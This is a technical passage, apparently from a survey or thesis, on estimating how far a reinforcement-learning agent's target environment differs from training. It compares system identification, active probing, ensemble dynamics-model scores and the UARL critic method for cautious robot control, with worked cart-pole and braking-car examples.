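The safest evidence is a specification, which requires no interaction with the target. A tape measure gives the length of a pole, and a manual gives the width of a rental car. For CARL's cart-pole and Duckietown targets, that one measurement is enough to compute the distance in physical parameters. But a specification covers only what somebody chose to measure, and it usually describes equipment when new, so it leaves out wear such as thinning brake pads.

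Logs recorded under another controller, such as a human driver or the robot's previous software, are almost as safe, because the risk of collecting them has already passed. They contain real transitions, so they reflect wear and other effects that manuals don't list. But they cover only the states and actions that the other controller chose. If a driver never braked hard, for example, the logs don't show how the car behaves in an emergency stop.

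Short probes carry some risk because the agent has to act in the target environment. It acts for only a few steps, in situations where mistakes do little harm. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk by leaving the robot's trained walking policy unchanged and varying only the commands it receives, such as speed and body height, in probes that last ten seconds. *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses far less data, characterising a new environment from at most four transitions collected with a policy from training.

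The agent's first cautious episode is the riskiest source of evidence and the most relevant, since it covers the states that the agent's plans lead to. The proposal to set γ and λ₂ by distance relies on this source alone, since it sets them only after the first round of adaptation. In the proposal's own test with a pole of length 1.0, every version of CARL (Reward) had already had a catastrophe by then. A catastrophe also ends the episode, so the agent collects the least data in the most dangerous targets.

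Caution changes where the agent goes, so a safe first episode at γ = 70 also doesn't show that γ = 0 would have been safe. The agent can reduce these problems by basing its initial estimate on a specification or logs and updating it after every transition. Four transitions take less than a tenth of a second in the standard cart-pole simulator.

### Why passive data can mislead

Data are passive if whoever collected them was doing a task rather than trying to find out what had changed. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) point out in *GalilAI* that an agent's policy determines its data, so the agent can overlook a shift in any part of the environment that its policy doesn't explore. Suppose a car's brakes work at half strength, but the agent driving it slows down for a turn by easing off the accelerator. Every transition matches training, so any estimator will put the distance at zero. That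 estimate is correct for the route the car has driven, but relying on it would be dangerous when the car has to brake hard.

Passive data can also reveal a shift but suggest the wrong cause. Sontakke and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in many different crosswinds. An engine then fails, and the aircraft pulls to one side. The agent has only seen wind do this, so it attributes the pull to a strong crosswind and sends more fuel to the engines, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might swing the nose from side to side, notice how poorly the aircraft responds, and conclude that an engine is damaged.

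### GalilAI's test of the familiar explanation

GalilAI automates the pilot's experiment. Sontakke and colleagues define a causal factor as a property, such as mass or wind, that the agent cannot change but that affects the results of its actions. They call a target out of task distribution only if a factor that training held constant has taken a new value. Even CARL's pole of length 2.5 would therefore be in distribution, because training varied the pole's length.

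The method has three steps:

1. The agent collects the familiar explanations. An encoder learned in training turns data from the target into a vector that describes the environment. All training environments whose vectors lie within a set distance of it form the belief set. If a robot fails to lift a block, the belief set consists of environments with heavy blocks.
2. The agent looks for an experiment. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits the trajectories from the target and the belief set into two tight, widely separated clusters. The score of a sequence is the smallest distance between trajectories in different clusters, minus the largest distance within each cluster.
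3. The agent checks the clusters. If the target is alone in one of them, the agent concludes that it is out of distribution. Otherwise the familiar explanation stands.

Suppose the block is light and the robot's motor is weak, but the belief set holds three training environments with heavy blocks. Trying to lift the block again leaves it on the table in the target and all three training environments, so that experiment scores 0. If the robot swings its empty arm, the arm moves 30 degrees in each training environment and 15 degrees in the target. This experiment scores 15 − 0 − 0 = 15 and puts the target in its own cluster. If the block had been heavy, the empty arm would have moved 30 degrees in all four environments.

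The clustering test could still go wrong when a familiar factor takes an extreme value. A block much heavier than any in training might slide so little under a push that it forms its own cluster, even though only its mass is new. Flagging such a block might still be welcome when the test is used to decide how cautious the agent should be.

Sontakke and colleagues built a baseline from ensembles of probabilistic networks like those in PETS. They fit one ensemble to a training environment and another to the target, then flagged the target if the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions exceeded a threshold, set to the average divergence over several random seeds.

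The experiments used ten random seeds for each pair of factor values, for both GalilAI and the baseline. On a simulated three-fingered robot handling a block, GalilAI raised no false alarms and caught every change in how often the robot's sensors updated. It caught changes in motor damping or block mass only when they were fairly large. On three simulated walking robots, it detected wind most easily. It often missed a 20 percent change in body mass on the half-cheetah and the hopper (a one-legged robot). It had the most trouble with gravity, where it began to detect changes only when they were larger. The baseline performed significantly worse, with low detection rates and many false alarms.

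GalilAI returns a yes or no, not a distance. It flags larger changes more often, so the fraction of repeated runs that flag a change could serve as a rough distance score, but each run requires more experiments in the target.

Those experiments are the main obstacle to using the method where failures have serious consequences. To separate gravity from body mass, the agent learned to let itself fall. To detect wind, it learned to use its body as a sail and to do front flips. To test its own mass without interference from friction, it did headstands. These experiments are sensible in a simulator, but in CARL's half-cheetah task, a head on the floor is classed as a catastrophe. GalilAI's score has no term for danger, and the agent has to try candidate sequences in the target to find out how well they separate the target from the belief set.

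### Inferring the parameters of the simulator

System identification goes further than detection by estimating which physical parameters changed and by how much. The usual method is to look for parameter values with which the simulator reproduces transitions recorded in the target. A Bayesian version gives every candidate value a probability, called its posterior probability:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood,

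where the prior is the candidate's probability before the data and the likelihood is the probability of the data if that candidate is true. The estimated distance can then take the uncertainty into account, for example as the share of the posterior that lies outside the training range.

Suppose an agent trained on poles of length 0.4 to 0.8 now faces a pole of length 1.0 and has to infer that length. In the standard simulator, when the pole is upright and motionless, one push on the cart changes the pole's angular speed by 0.146/l radians per second, where l is the length. Each measurement of this change has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The agent considers ten candidate lengths, five inside the training range and five outside, each with a prior of 10 percent. It measures a change of 0.15 on its first push, and the average over four pushes is also 0.15.

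| Length | Predicted change | Posterior after one push | Posterior after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (outside) | 0.488 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.244 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.209 | 7.4% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.183 | 28.0% | 8.5% |
| 1.0 (outside) | 0.146 | 50.7% | 91.3% |
| 1.5 (outside) | 0.098 | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| 2.0 (outside) | 0.073 | 1.9% | 0% |
| 2.5 (outside) | 0.059 | 0.5% | 0% |

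The share outside the range starts at 50 percent, rises to 64 percent after one push and reaches 91.5 percent after four. If the average is still 0.15 after ten pushes, the share is 99.7 percent.

This share measures how sure the agent is that the pole lies outside the range, not how far outside it lies. The share would also reach nearly 100 percent for a pole of length 0.85 after enough pushes. To estimate the shift's size, the agent can average the pole's distance outside the range, in range widths, over the posterior. The true distance is 0.5, and the estimate is 0.53 after one push, 0.46 after four and 0.50 after ten.

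The prior has to extend beyond the training range. If the agent considers only the five lengths it trained on, it will assign zero probability to lengths outside that range, whatever it measures. After one push it assigns 78 percent probability to length 0.8, and after ten it is almost certain of that wrong answer. It can still detect the mistake by checking whether that length fits the measurements. If the pole's length were 0.8, the expected change would be 0.183, but the average of ten pushes is 3.5 standard errors lower.

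The example has one unknown and a simple formula for the likelihood, but for most simulators, nobody can write one down. An older method that doesn't need the formula, approximate Bayesian computation, draws parameter values from the prior, simulates each one, and keeps those whose trajectories closely resemble the real one. It becomes slow with many parameters because almost no simulation comes close. In *BayesSim*, Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019) instead train a model on simulated trajectories to output a distribution over the parameters that could have produced each one, then apply the model to the real trajectory to get a posterior. They found that policies trained on parameters drawn from this posterior were more robust than those trained on parameters drawn from the prior.

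*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026) addresses much larger problems, with up to 39 physical parameters and another 16,384 numbers that describe the environment. It trains the policy to maximize return averaged over the posterior, on the grounds that a single best fit overfits when the simulator is imperfect and real data are scarce. A designer could use the same averaging to estimate loss of return, by running the trained policy in simulators with parameters drawn from the posterior and comparing its average return with its return in training. Any crashes would happen in simulation, but the estimate would miss anything the simulator cannot represent.

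### Changes that look alike

The pole example assumed that everything except the length was known. But the pole's response to a push depends on the motor's force divided by the pole's length, so a pole of length 0.5 pushed by a motor at half strength responds exactly like a pole of length 1.0 pushed by a motor at full strength. An agent that assumes the motor is at full strength will conclude that the pole is too long, when the pole is well within the training range and the motor is weak.

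If the agent observes only the pole, the posterior keeps two or more separate peaks however many pushes the agent makes. Aljalbout and colleagues describe this as a general feature of the problem, since many different parameter settings can generate the same trajectories. Averaging over the peaks can be misleading. If half the probability is on a familiar pole and half on one of length 1.5, the average distance corresponds to a pole with zero probability under the posterior.

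The cart's acceleration shows whether the motor or the pole has changed, because it depends on the motor's force but not on the pole's length. A motor at half strength accelerates the cart half as much. The distinction matters for safety because the short pole falls 41 percent faster than the long one, while the weak motor has less force to catch a falling pole.

Similar ambiguities are common in real robots. When a four-legged robot crosses ice, it may be hard to tell whether odd behaviour comes from the ground or from worn motors (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning What Matters*). A heavier load and higher friction both show up as resistance to acceleration (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*).

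### Choosing motions that tell them apart

Active system identification chooses motions for what they will reveal. The usual measure is Fisher information, which is high when a small change in a parameter would noticeably change the trajectory. For one parameter and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it is

I = Σ (change in next state per unit change in the parameter)² / σ²,

summed over the steps of the trajectory. No unbiased estimate of the parameter can have a variance below 1/I.

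For the pole, the smallest possible standard error from one push is therefore 0.05 at a length of 0.5, 0.2 at 1.0 and 1.3 at 2.5. Long poles all respond weakly, so a few pushes can show that a pole is far outside the range, but measuring how far takes many more.

In *ASID*, Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) need only one real episode. They first train an exploration policy in the simulator, rewarding it for collecting data with high Fisher information about the simulator's parameters. The true values are unknown, so they average this reward over many plausible ones. The robot runs the policy once in the real environment. They then replay its actions in the simulator and adjust the parameters until the simulated and real trajectories match. Finally, they train a policy for the task in the corrected simulator.

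Exploring the target environment to identify its parameters works because it usually takes less precision than the task. For example, a robot must know a ball's mass to hit it to a chosen spot, but it can learn the mass just by touching the ball. In real-world tests, a robot arm using ASID balanced rods with unknown mass distributions in 6 of 9 attempts and slid a puck into a chosen zone in 7 of 10. A policy trained on a wide range of simulated parameters, with no exploration, succeeded in 0 of 9 and 3 of 10. ASID did worst with rods whose centre of mass was near the middle, balancing one of three, which Memmel and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in the data.

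*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) applies the approach to walking robots. Its method, SPI-Active, had lower normalised prediction error than a version without active exploration in all three reported comparisons (0.67 against 0.87, 0.72 against 0.89, and 0.91 against 0.95). The version without active exploration controlled the body's tilt poorly, probably because its motions had hardly exercised the relevant parameters.

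Shin and colleagues found a weakness in rewarding total information. A motion can be very informative about two parameters taken together and still fail to separate them. Their example is a system in which one parameter sets the response to force and another sets the damping, which grows with speed. Suppose a probe has two steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and both force and speed equal 1 at each step. The information about each parameter is 2, and so is the overlap between them. The information that is specific to the force parameter is

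2 − 2²/2 = 0,

because a change in damping could produce the same data. Now suppose the probe applies force only in the first step, from rest, and coasts at speed 1 in the second. The information about each parameter falls to 1, but the overlap is 0, so all of it is usable.

In a simulated test of this kind, Shin and colleagues fitted the parameters to both sorts of trajectory, and in each case the remaining error was close to the noise level. But the parameters fitted to the overlapping data were far from the true ones and predicted new trajectories badly. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that the agent has identified what changed. Shin and colleagues' method, IDTD, splits each probe into five segments and searches for motions in which every parameter has a distinct effect in at least one segment.

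Yu and colleagues' method, QOED, instead focuses on the parameters that the data can identify. On a simulated humanoid, it selected 16 of 119 parameters, which accounted for 53 percent of the error in predicted dynamics.

Tests of QOED also showed that parameter errors can be a poor guide to errors in the dynamics. On a simulated four-legged robot, QOED and a method that sought information about every parameter had the same average parameter error, 8.48, but QOED's error in predicted motion was 0.29 and the other method's was 1.19. With dozens of parameters, it is therefore safer to calculate distance from the fitted simulator's predictions than from its parameter values.

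Shin and colleagues compared these methods on three simulated robots. The table gives the average parameter error as a percentage of the range searched.

| Robot | Parameters | IDTD | SPI-Active | QOED | Ordinary motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (four-legged) | 50 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 36.7 | 11.2 |
| G1 (humanoid) | 68 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| Crazyflie (drone) | 17 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

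Active probing helped a great deal on the humanoid and very little on the drone, and probing with a badly matched objective did worse than ordinary motion. On the four-legged robot, ordinary motion was enough to achieve most of the reduction in falls. A policy trained with the simulator's default parameters fell in 22.4 percent of trials. Retraining with parameters identified from ordinary walking cut this to 2.6 percent, and retraining with parameters identified from IDTD's probes cut it to 0.7 percent. On a real humanoid, identification from ordinary motion reduced prediction error by 11.9 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for IDTD and 10.0 percent for SPI-Active. Shin and colleagues report that improvements in the real robot's control remain limited.

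Given these results, a cautious agent should probably learn what it can from ordinary motion before trying anything more vigorous. The objectives behind ASID and IDTD reward information but don't penalise catastrophes, and Shin and colleagues observe that SPI-Active's objective can favour aggressive movements of the robot's body. Keeping the walking policy fixed reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since that policy may fail in the target.

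It also helps to ignore uncertainty that has no bearing on the task. Zheng and colleagues use a reward-based measure of discrepancy to favour actions with uncertain results when choosing each experiment, and to penalise such actions when training the policy. An agent adapting to a target where mistakes are serious has reason to do both, because the actions that would teach it most are often the riskiest.

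### Learned embeddings and adaptation modules

An agent can also describe the target without naming physical parameters. Raileanu and colleagues train an encoder to turn a few transitions into an embedding vector, and a decoder to predict the next state from the current state, the action and that vector. Since the decoder receives no other history, the vector must encode whatever distinguishes one environment's dynamics from another's. The distance from the target's vector to the nearest training vector could serve as a score.

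The training set covered winds or currents from three quarters of all directions, and the test set covered the remaining quarter. In a plot of the embeddings, the unseen directions continued the curve formed by the familiar ones. That is encouraging, but all the winds had the same strength. The encoder also scales every vector to length 1, so no two embeddings can be more than 2 apart. A wind ten times as strong might therefore get an embedding close to that of a gentle breeze.

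An adaptation module continuously estimates a vector describing the environment while the robot operates. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy and an adaptation module entirely in simulation, then used both on a real four-legged robot without further training. During training, the policy receives a vector computed from the simulator's true parameters, and the module learns to reproduce this vector from recent states and actions. Running the module in the target environment adds no risk beyond that of operating the robot.

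More recent modules follow the same pattern but use different training signals. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025), for example, learns its vector by predicting the robot's next states from its history.

These estimates take time to settle. *TAM* (2026) abruptly changed the physical parameters of a simulated robot arm in 20 trajectories. The original module needed 4.6 seconds to recover to its usual error of 1.83 degrees, compared with about 14 degrees without the module. Further training cut the recovery to 1.7 seconds, which would still be too slow for cart-pole, where the pole can fall in less time.

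Tests of these encoders are often less demanding than a distance estimate requires. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) divides the range of a hidden parameter into five segments, trains on the first, third and fifth, and tests on the other two. In a brick-sliding task, the robot needed 3.36 attempts on the unseen segments and 3.14 on the familiar ones. Both unseen segments lie between familiar ones, so the result is little evidence of how an encoder would handle a value far outside the training range, such as a pole three times as long as any in training.

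Xu and colleagues tested targets further from training. They trained an encoder on robots that varied in mass but not in joint damping, then tested it on robots with different damping. The encoder arranged the unseen damping values in order, apparently because heavy limbs and stiff joints both resist motion. They similarly explain its response to a broken joint by saying that it encodes the break as extreme damping and mass.

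This is useful for control, because the robot can respond to a new problem as it would to a familiar one that affects it similarly. For estimating distance, it has the same weakness as the crosswind explanation, because the encoder can give a new factor the vector of a familiar one. Xu and colleagues also found that when the factors varied in training had only weak effects, the encoder compressed larger unseen changes into too small a range. Its vectors may then be in the right order but far too close together.

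Tests of RMA's adaptation module on a simulated hopper show how much an encoder's errors can reduce the return. Halving the body mass reduced the return from 3,102 to 3,092, but doubling it reduced the return to 563. A version of the policy that received its vector from the simulator's parameters instead of the module had a return of 2,747 at double mass, so most of the loss probably came from the module's poor estimate of the vector for an unfamiliar body. An agent should check that its vector correctly predicts the next few transitions before treating the vector's closeness to those from training as a sign that the target is familiar.

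## Scoring the target with models learned in training

An agent like CARL's already predicts the next state at every step in order to plan, so in the target environment it can compare each prediction with the actual next state. The mismatch is a score of how much the target differs from training. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation and requires no new model, physical parameters or special experiments.

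### Four scores from one ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has M networks, and network m predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state, with mean μₘ and standard deviation σₘ. Let μ̄ be the average of the means and s′ the next state the agent observes. The formulas below are for a single coordinate of the state, such as the cart's speed. If the state has several coordinates, the agent adds or averages the results.

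- Normalised prediction error is ((s′ − μ̄) / c)², where c is the typical size of the ensemble's error on held-out training data. It rises when the dynamics have changed, and also when the agent reaches a state where its networks predict badly. Dividing by c puts coordinates with different units on one scale.
- Negative log-likelihood is log σₘ + (s′ − μₘ)² / (2σₘ²), plus a constant, averaged over the networks. Probabilistic networks minimise this quantity in training. Since it divides by the noise that the network itself predicts, a large error counts for little where outcomes are normally random, and a small error counts for a lot where the network is confident.
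- Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the networks' means, (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)². It responds to unfamiliar states and actions. The observed next state doesn't appear in the formula.
- Minimum sampled error is the smallest value of (s′ − x)² over all particles x drawn from the networks' distributions. It rises only if the outcome is far from everything the ensemble treated as likely.

The last score comes from Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), draws 200 particles from each of five networks of the kind used in PETS and scores a transition by the minimum prediction error over the particles. The minimum worked better than the mean, median or maximum. Their explanation is that one correct prediction should be enough to call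 a transition familiar.

Scores that use the action and its outcome can detect a change even when the policy compensates for it. In Haider and colleagues' cart-pole tests, the policy corrected for severe disturbances so well that its return fell by only 2 percent, and the pole rarely left familiar positions. Detectors that used only states mostly missed the disturbances, while PEDM detected them because the same action no longer had the same effect.

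### An error that all five models share

Suppose five networks have learned to predict a car's motion using data only from dry roads. When the agent brakes on a wet road, they predict that the car will travel 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.10 metres in the next step. The car actually travels 0.16 metres. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.006 metres, but their average is wrong by 0.06 metres, almost ten times as much.

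The table gives all four scores for this transition, assuming a typical held-out error of 0.02 metres. The two columns differ in how much noise the networks predict.

| Score | Networks predict noise of 0.02 m | Networks predict noise of 0.005 m |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (as a standard deviation) | 0.006 m | 0.006 m |
| Normalised prediction error | 9 | 9 |
| Negative log-likelihood of a network that predicts 0.10, above its value for a perfect prediction | 4.5 | 72 |
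| Distance from the outcome to the nearest of 1,000 particles | about 0.002 m | about 0.036 m |

Disagreement gives no warning in either column. Log-likelihood is 16 times as high in the second column, although the predictions and the outcome are the same, so its size depends heavily on whether the networks predict noise correctly. PEDM's score is nearly zero in the first column because a few of the 1,000 particles land near 0.16. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that with enough particles the minimum would approach zero even in an anomalous environment. They did not see this in their tests, where a particle had to match up to 23 coordinates at once. The risk is greater in systems with only a few coordinates.

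The networks' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = disagreement + (s′ − μ̄)².

In the example, 0.00364 = 0.00004 + 0.0036, so disagreement accounts for about 1 percent of the error. The rest is a mistake that all five networks share because they were trained on the same dry roads, and no statistic computed from their predictions alone can reveal it.

When Haider and colleagues scored transitions by the variance of the particles instead of the prediction error, detection was worse in all four of their tasks and no better than guessing in two. They conjecture that ensemble members often make similar predictions in anomalous states that are both wrong and overconfident.

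In *Nothing to Disagree About* (December 2026), Khan and Šiljak show how misleading disagreement between models can be. They trained three networks to predict what a robot's camera would see as the robot pushed a block around a table. They then changed the simulated world partway through each of 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change.

| Change | True error in the block's position | Error against the next camera frame | Disagreement |
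|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block, at the step it happens | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the networks became much less accurate but agreed with each other more. An alarm based on their disagreement, set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs, went off in only 2 percent of slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

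Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the networks ignoring how the block had responded to earlier pushes, even though their input included earlier frames that showed this. A change in friction therefore didn't make the networks' predictions diverge from one another. For the same reason, Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. CARL's networks receive positions and speeds instead of images, but their only input is the present state and action, so they have no record of earlier responses.

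Disagreement, unlike prediction error, needs no observed outcome, so a planner can compute it for a plan before taking the first step, and an agent can compute it from logged states and actions. It is most reliable close to the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and prediction error when five networks were tested on situations typical of the trained policy, but only 0.027 with random actions. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement ranked errors fairly well one step ahead but hardly better than chance over a long imagined plan.

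It therefore makes sense to interpret disagreement and prediction error differently. High disagreement suggests that the agent has reached unfamiliar states. High prediction error with low disagreement suggests that familiar actions in familiar states now have different results. The second case is more dangerous for CARL, because its pessimism only works if some of its particles resemble what will happen.

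### From one transition to a score for the target

A single error is weak evidence that the target is far from training, because models also make errors in training environments. Turning the errors into a score for the target takes four steps.

1. Copy the ensemble at the end of pretraining and freeze the copy, so that later learning can't change it.
2. Run the agent in training environments that the networks have never fitted. Record the average b(t) and the standard deviation v(t) of the chosen score at each time step t.
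3. In the target, compute the score h(t) of each transition and subtract the normal level: z(t) = (h(t) − b(t)) / v(t).
4. Average z(t) over the episode, or over a sliding window.

In step 2, it is better to hold out whole environments than scattered transitions. A network that has fitted most of the transitions from a pole of length 0.6 will predict the remaining ones unusually well, so b(t) will be too low to represent a new pole within the training range.

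The level needs its own value for each time step because errors vary over a normal episode. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a model's errors tend to rise later in an episode, particularly near its end or when the body touches something. Of the fifteen detectors they tested, eight appeared to find an anomaly late in episodes that contained none. Haider and colleagues found that several detectors gave their highest scores at the start of an episode, while the robot moves into its normal position, only because this brief phase makes up little of the training data.

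Caution makes time steps harder to match. A cautious car drives slowly, so at step 50 it may still be approaching a corner that a car using the ordinary planner would already have reached. The designer can avoid this mismatch by collecting the held-out episodes at the caution setting the agent will use in the target.

Averaging matters because changes in dynamics persist, while most random errors don't. If the errors are independent, averaging 20 of them cuts their standard deviation by a factor of about 4.5 but doesn't reduce a constant shift. Mittag and colleagues found that averaging over 20 steps improved their detector more than correcting for the time step did, but it also delayed the alarm. In cart-pole, 20 steps take 0.4 seconds.

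Averaging over a whole episode can hide a short but serious change. Suppose a car's normalised error is 1 for 190 steps and 9 for the 10 steps it spends on a wet patch. The average over the episode is only 1.4, but the highest average over any 10 consecutive steps is 9. If the wet patch comes just before a sharp bend, the 10-step average is the better guide. An average is still better than a sum, because a catastrophe ends the episode early and would make the sum smaller in the most dangerous targets.

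### Networks that learned from many environments

Haider and colleagues trained PEDM on a single environment. The errors of CARL's ensemble are harder to interpret because it learned from many environments without access to the variable that distinguished them.

Take the first push on an upright, motionless pole, whose response is proportional to one over its length. Suppose each network has learned the exact average and spread of this response for lengths drawn evenly from 0.4 to 0.8. If c is that spread, the normalised error depends only on the length:

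| Length | Distance outside the training range, in range widths | Normalised prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 21.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 9.3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 12.4 |
| 2.5 | 4.25 | 14.5 |

The high score for the pole of length 0.3 is reasonable, since very short poles respond much more strongly than any in training. But the pole of length 0.4 is within the training range and still scores higher than the pole of length 1.0, which is outside it. More pushes from the same position would not correct this, because the same pole would produce the same error each time. Subtracting the average training score, which is 1, doesn't change the order either.

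Disagreement between the networks does not help in this idealised case. It is zero in every row because all the networks have learned the same average and the same spread. Uncertainty about the pole's length appears only in the noise that each network predicts.

One remedy is to give the networks the last few transitions as input, as RMA's adaptation module does. They could then estimate the pole's length and predict the effect of the next push accurately for any length in the training range. The normal level of error would drop, and an error that remained after several pushes would be a better sign that the pole is unfamiliar. The networks might also extrapolate correctly to a pole of length 1.0, which would then get a low score. This would be acceptable if the score is used to set how cautiously the agent acts, since a model that predicts the target well can also be used to plan in it.

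### Frozen and fine-tuned models

CARL's refitting on target data lets the agent adapt, but it also ruins the ensemble as a measure of distance from training. Suppose the networks' average prediction for the braking car rises from 0.10 metres to 0.12, 0.14 and then 0.16 as they are refitted on data from the wet road. Their error falls from 0.06 metres to zero, so the target seems to move closer to training and finally become identical to it, even though the road is as wet as it was at the start. A copy of the ensemble frozen before refitting gives an error of 0.06 metres every time.

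Both errors are useful because the frozen copy's error measures how much the target differs from training, while the refitted ensemble's error measures how much the agent still has to learn. An agent that used only the frozen copy's error would stay cautious in an unusual target even after mastering it. With only the ensemble's error, it could treat the whole target as familiar after a few accurate predictions on an easy stretch of road.

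Even when the scoring model is frozen, the score can change as the agent changes its behaviour. If the car starts braking harder, the wet road matters more and the score rises. To find out whether the environment itself has changed, the agent should compare scores for similar states and actions.

### Critics trained to disagree

If an ensemble's members agree too readily in unfamiliar conditions, a designer can try training them to disagree there. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) does this with critics, which are networks that estimate Q(s, a), the discounted return an agent will earn if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The method, uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning (UARL), checks whether a policy is ready for the target without running it there.

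UARL uses three sets of data. Nominal data come from environments in which the policy should work well. Repulsive data come from simulations with a wider range of one physical parameter, such as mass. A small third set comes from the target, where a safe existing controller collects it. Each critic then minimises

average of (Q(s, a) − y)² over the nominal data + k × average of exp(−(Q(s, a) − y)² / 2w²) over the repulsive data.

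Here y is the reward received plus the same critic's discounted value for the next state and action. A correct critic would match y on average. The first term pulls Q towards y, as in ordinary training. The second term is greatest when Q equals y, so minimising it pushes Q away from y on the repulsive data. The weight k keeps the second term at about 10 percent of the total, and w is 0.01.

The intended result is that critics agree on nominal data and differ on anything less familiar. The method then works as a loop:

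1. Train the policy and the critics on the nominal and repulsive data.
2. Compute the variance of the critics' values on the target data.
3. If it is below a threshold, deploy the policy.
4. If not, move the repulsive data into the nominal set, widen the parameter's range to produce new repulsive data, and return to step 1.

The target's variance should fall as the loop continues and the training environments move towards the target. This fall reflects a real reduction in distance, unlike the falling error of a refitted dynamics model. If the variance never falls below the threshold, Danesh and colleagues advise stopping, because the simulator may be varying the wrong things or the target data may be unrepresentative.

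They define the threshold inconsistently. Their text sets it at the 5th percentile of the variances in 100 familiar rollouts, which would flag 95 of those 100 as unfamiliar. Their graphs mark a 95 percent limit, which is presumably what they used. An appendix gives a third rule that adds a variance to a standard deviation, which have different units.

### What UARL achieved

Danesh and colleagues tested UARL in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they widened the range of body mass in stages, from the normal mass to 5 and then 10 times as much. With UARL, the critics' variance separated familiar from unfamiliar masses at every stage. Four other ensemble methods did so at only some stages or at none. One of these methods separated the masses clearly after the first round of fine-tuning but rarely after the second.

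They also ran each stage's policy in the target to see what would have happened without the threshold. Policies with high variance on the target data earned much lower returns there. This supports using the variance as a warning, but the evidence covers only three stages for each of two algorithms, and each successive stage trained on masses closer to the target's. Wider training would raise returns and lower variance even if the variance contained no separate information about the target.

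In another test, on half-cheetah, UARL trained on 999 rollouts at a friction of 0.5 and trained its critics to give differing estimates on another 999 at 0.6. When friction jumped to 0.8 mid-episode, only the variance of UARL's critics rose above its normal range. Three other methods showed no reliable change, but they lost less return than UARL because they had trained on 99 rollouts from the target.

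The most realistic test used ANYmal, a real four-legged robot. The target data came from ten rollouts of a safe controller on the robot. Danesh and colleagues first trained a policy on simulated robots whose mass differed from the standard by up to 1 kilogram. It walked well in simulation, but the critics' variance on the real data exceeded the threshold, so UARL rejected it. After they extended the range to 3 kilograms and trained for another 1,000 steps, the variance no longer exceeded the threshold. They used the same procedure for ground friction. The final policy completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and terrazzo, even with a 3-kilogram payload.

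A payload of that size lies one range width outside the first training range and at the edge of the second. The trials are good evidence that the accepted policy was safe, but Danesh and colleagues report no trials of the rejected policy on the robot, so the trials provide no evidence that it was dangerous. A threshold that rejected every policy until the second round would have produced the same outcome.

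The method also has several weaknesses as an estimate of distance. It uses only two critics, so the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between two numbers, which can coincide by chance. The loss doesn't compare the critics with each other, so both can move away from y in the same direction. The push is also very short-ranged. With w at 0.01, the second term drops to 1 percent of its maximum once a critic is 0.03 from y and has almost no effect beyond that.

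The critics' variance depends only on the states and actions in the target data, so, like the disagreement of dynamics models, it does not reflect what happened after each action. Higher friction raised it on half-cheetah presumably because the body soon moved differently and entered unusual states. The friction also changed in the same direction as in the repulsive data. If a target differs in something that the simulator never varied, UARL's training does not teach the critics to disagree about it.

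### Does every parameter shift change the value?

Danesh and colleagues support UARL with a theoretical result, Proposition 4.3, which would be very useful if it were true. Let φ stand for the simulator's parameters and φₜ for the target's, and let Q and Qₜ be the correct values of the policy's actions in each. The proposition claims that if φₜ lies outside the training range, then

largest difference between Q and Qₜ ≥ [δ(L_R + L_T L_Q) / (1 + δ)] × |φₜ − φ|.

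L_R and L_T limit how quickly rewards and dynamics can change, and L_Q measures how steeply Qₜ varies between states and actions. Danesh and colleagues claim that any parameter shift produces a gap in value at least proportional to the shift, and infer that the critics' variance will reliably detect it.

Colour, which they list among the parameters a simulator may vary, is a counterexample to the proposition. Suppose a robot senses only its joints and speed, and someone paints it a colour it never had in training. Every action leads to the same next state and reward as before, so Q and Qₜ are identical and the gap is zero. With δ = 0.99, all three constants equal to 1 and a colour shift of 1, the proposition requires a gap of at least 0.995. The car with doubled mass and doubled engine force is another counterexample, since it accelerates as before.

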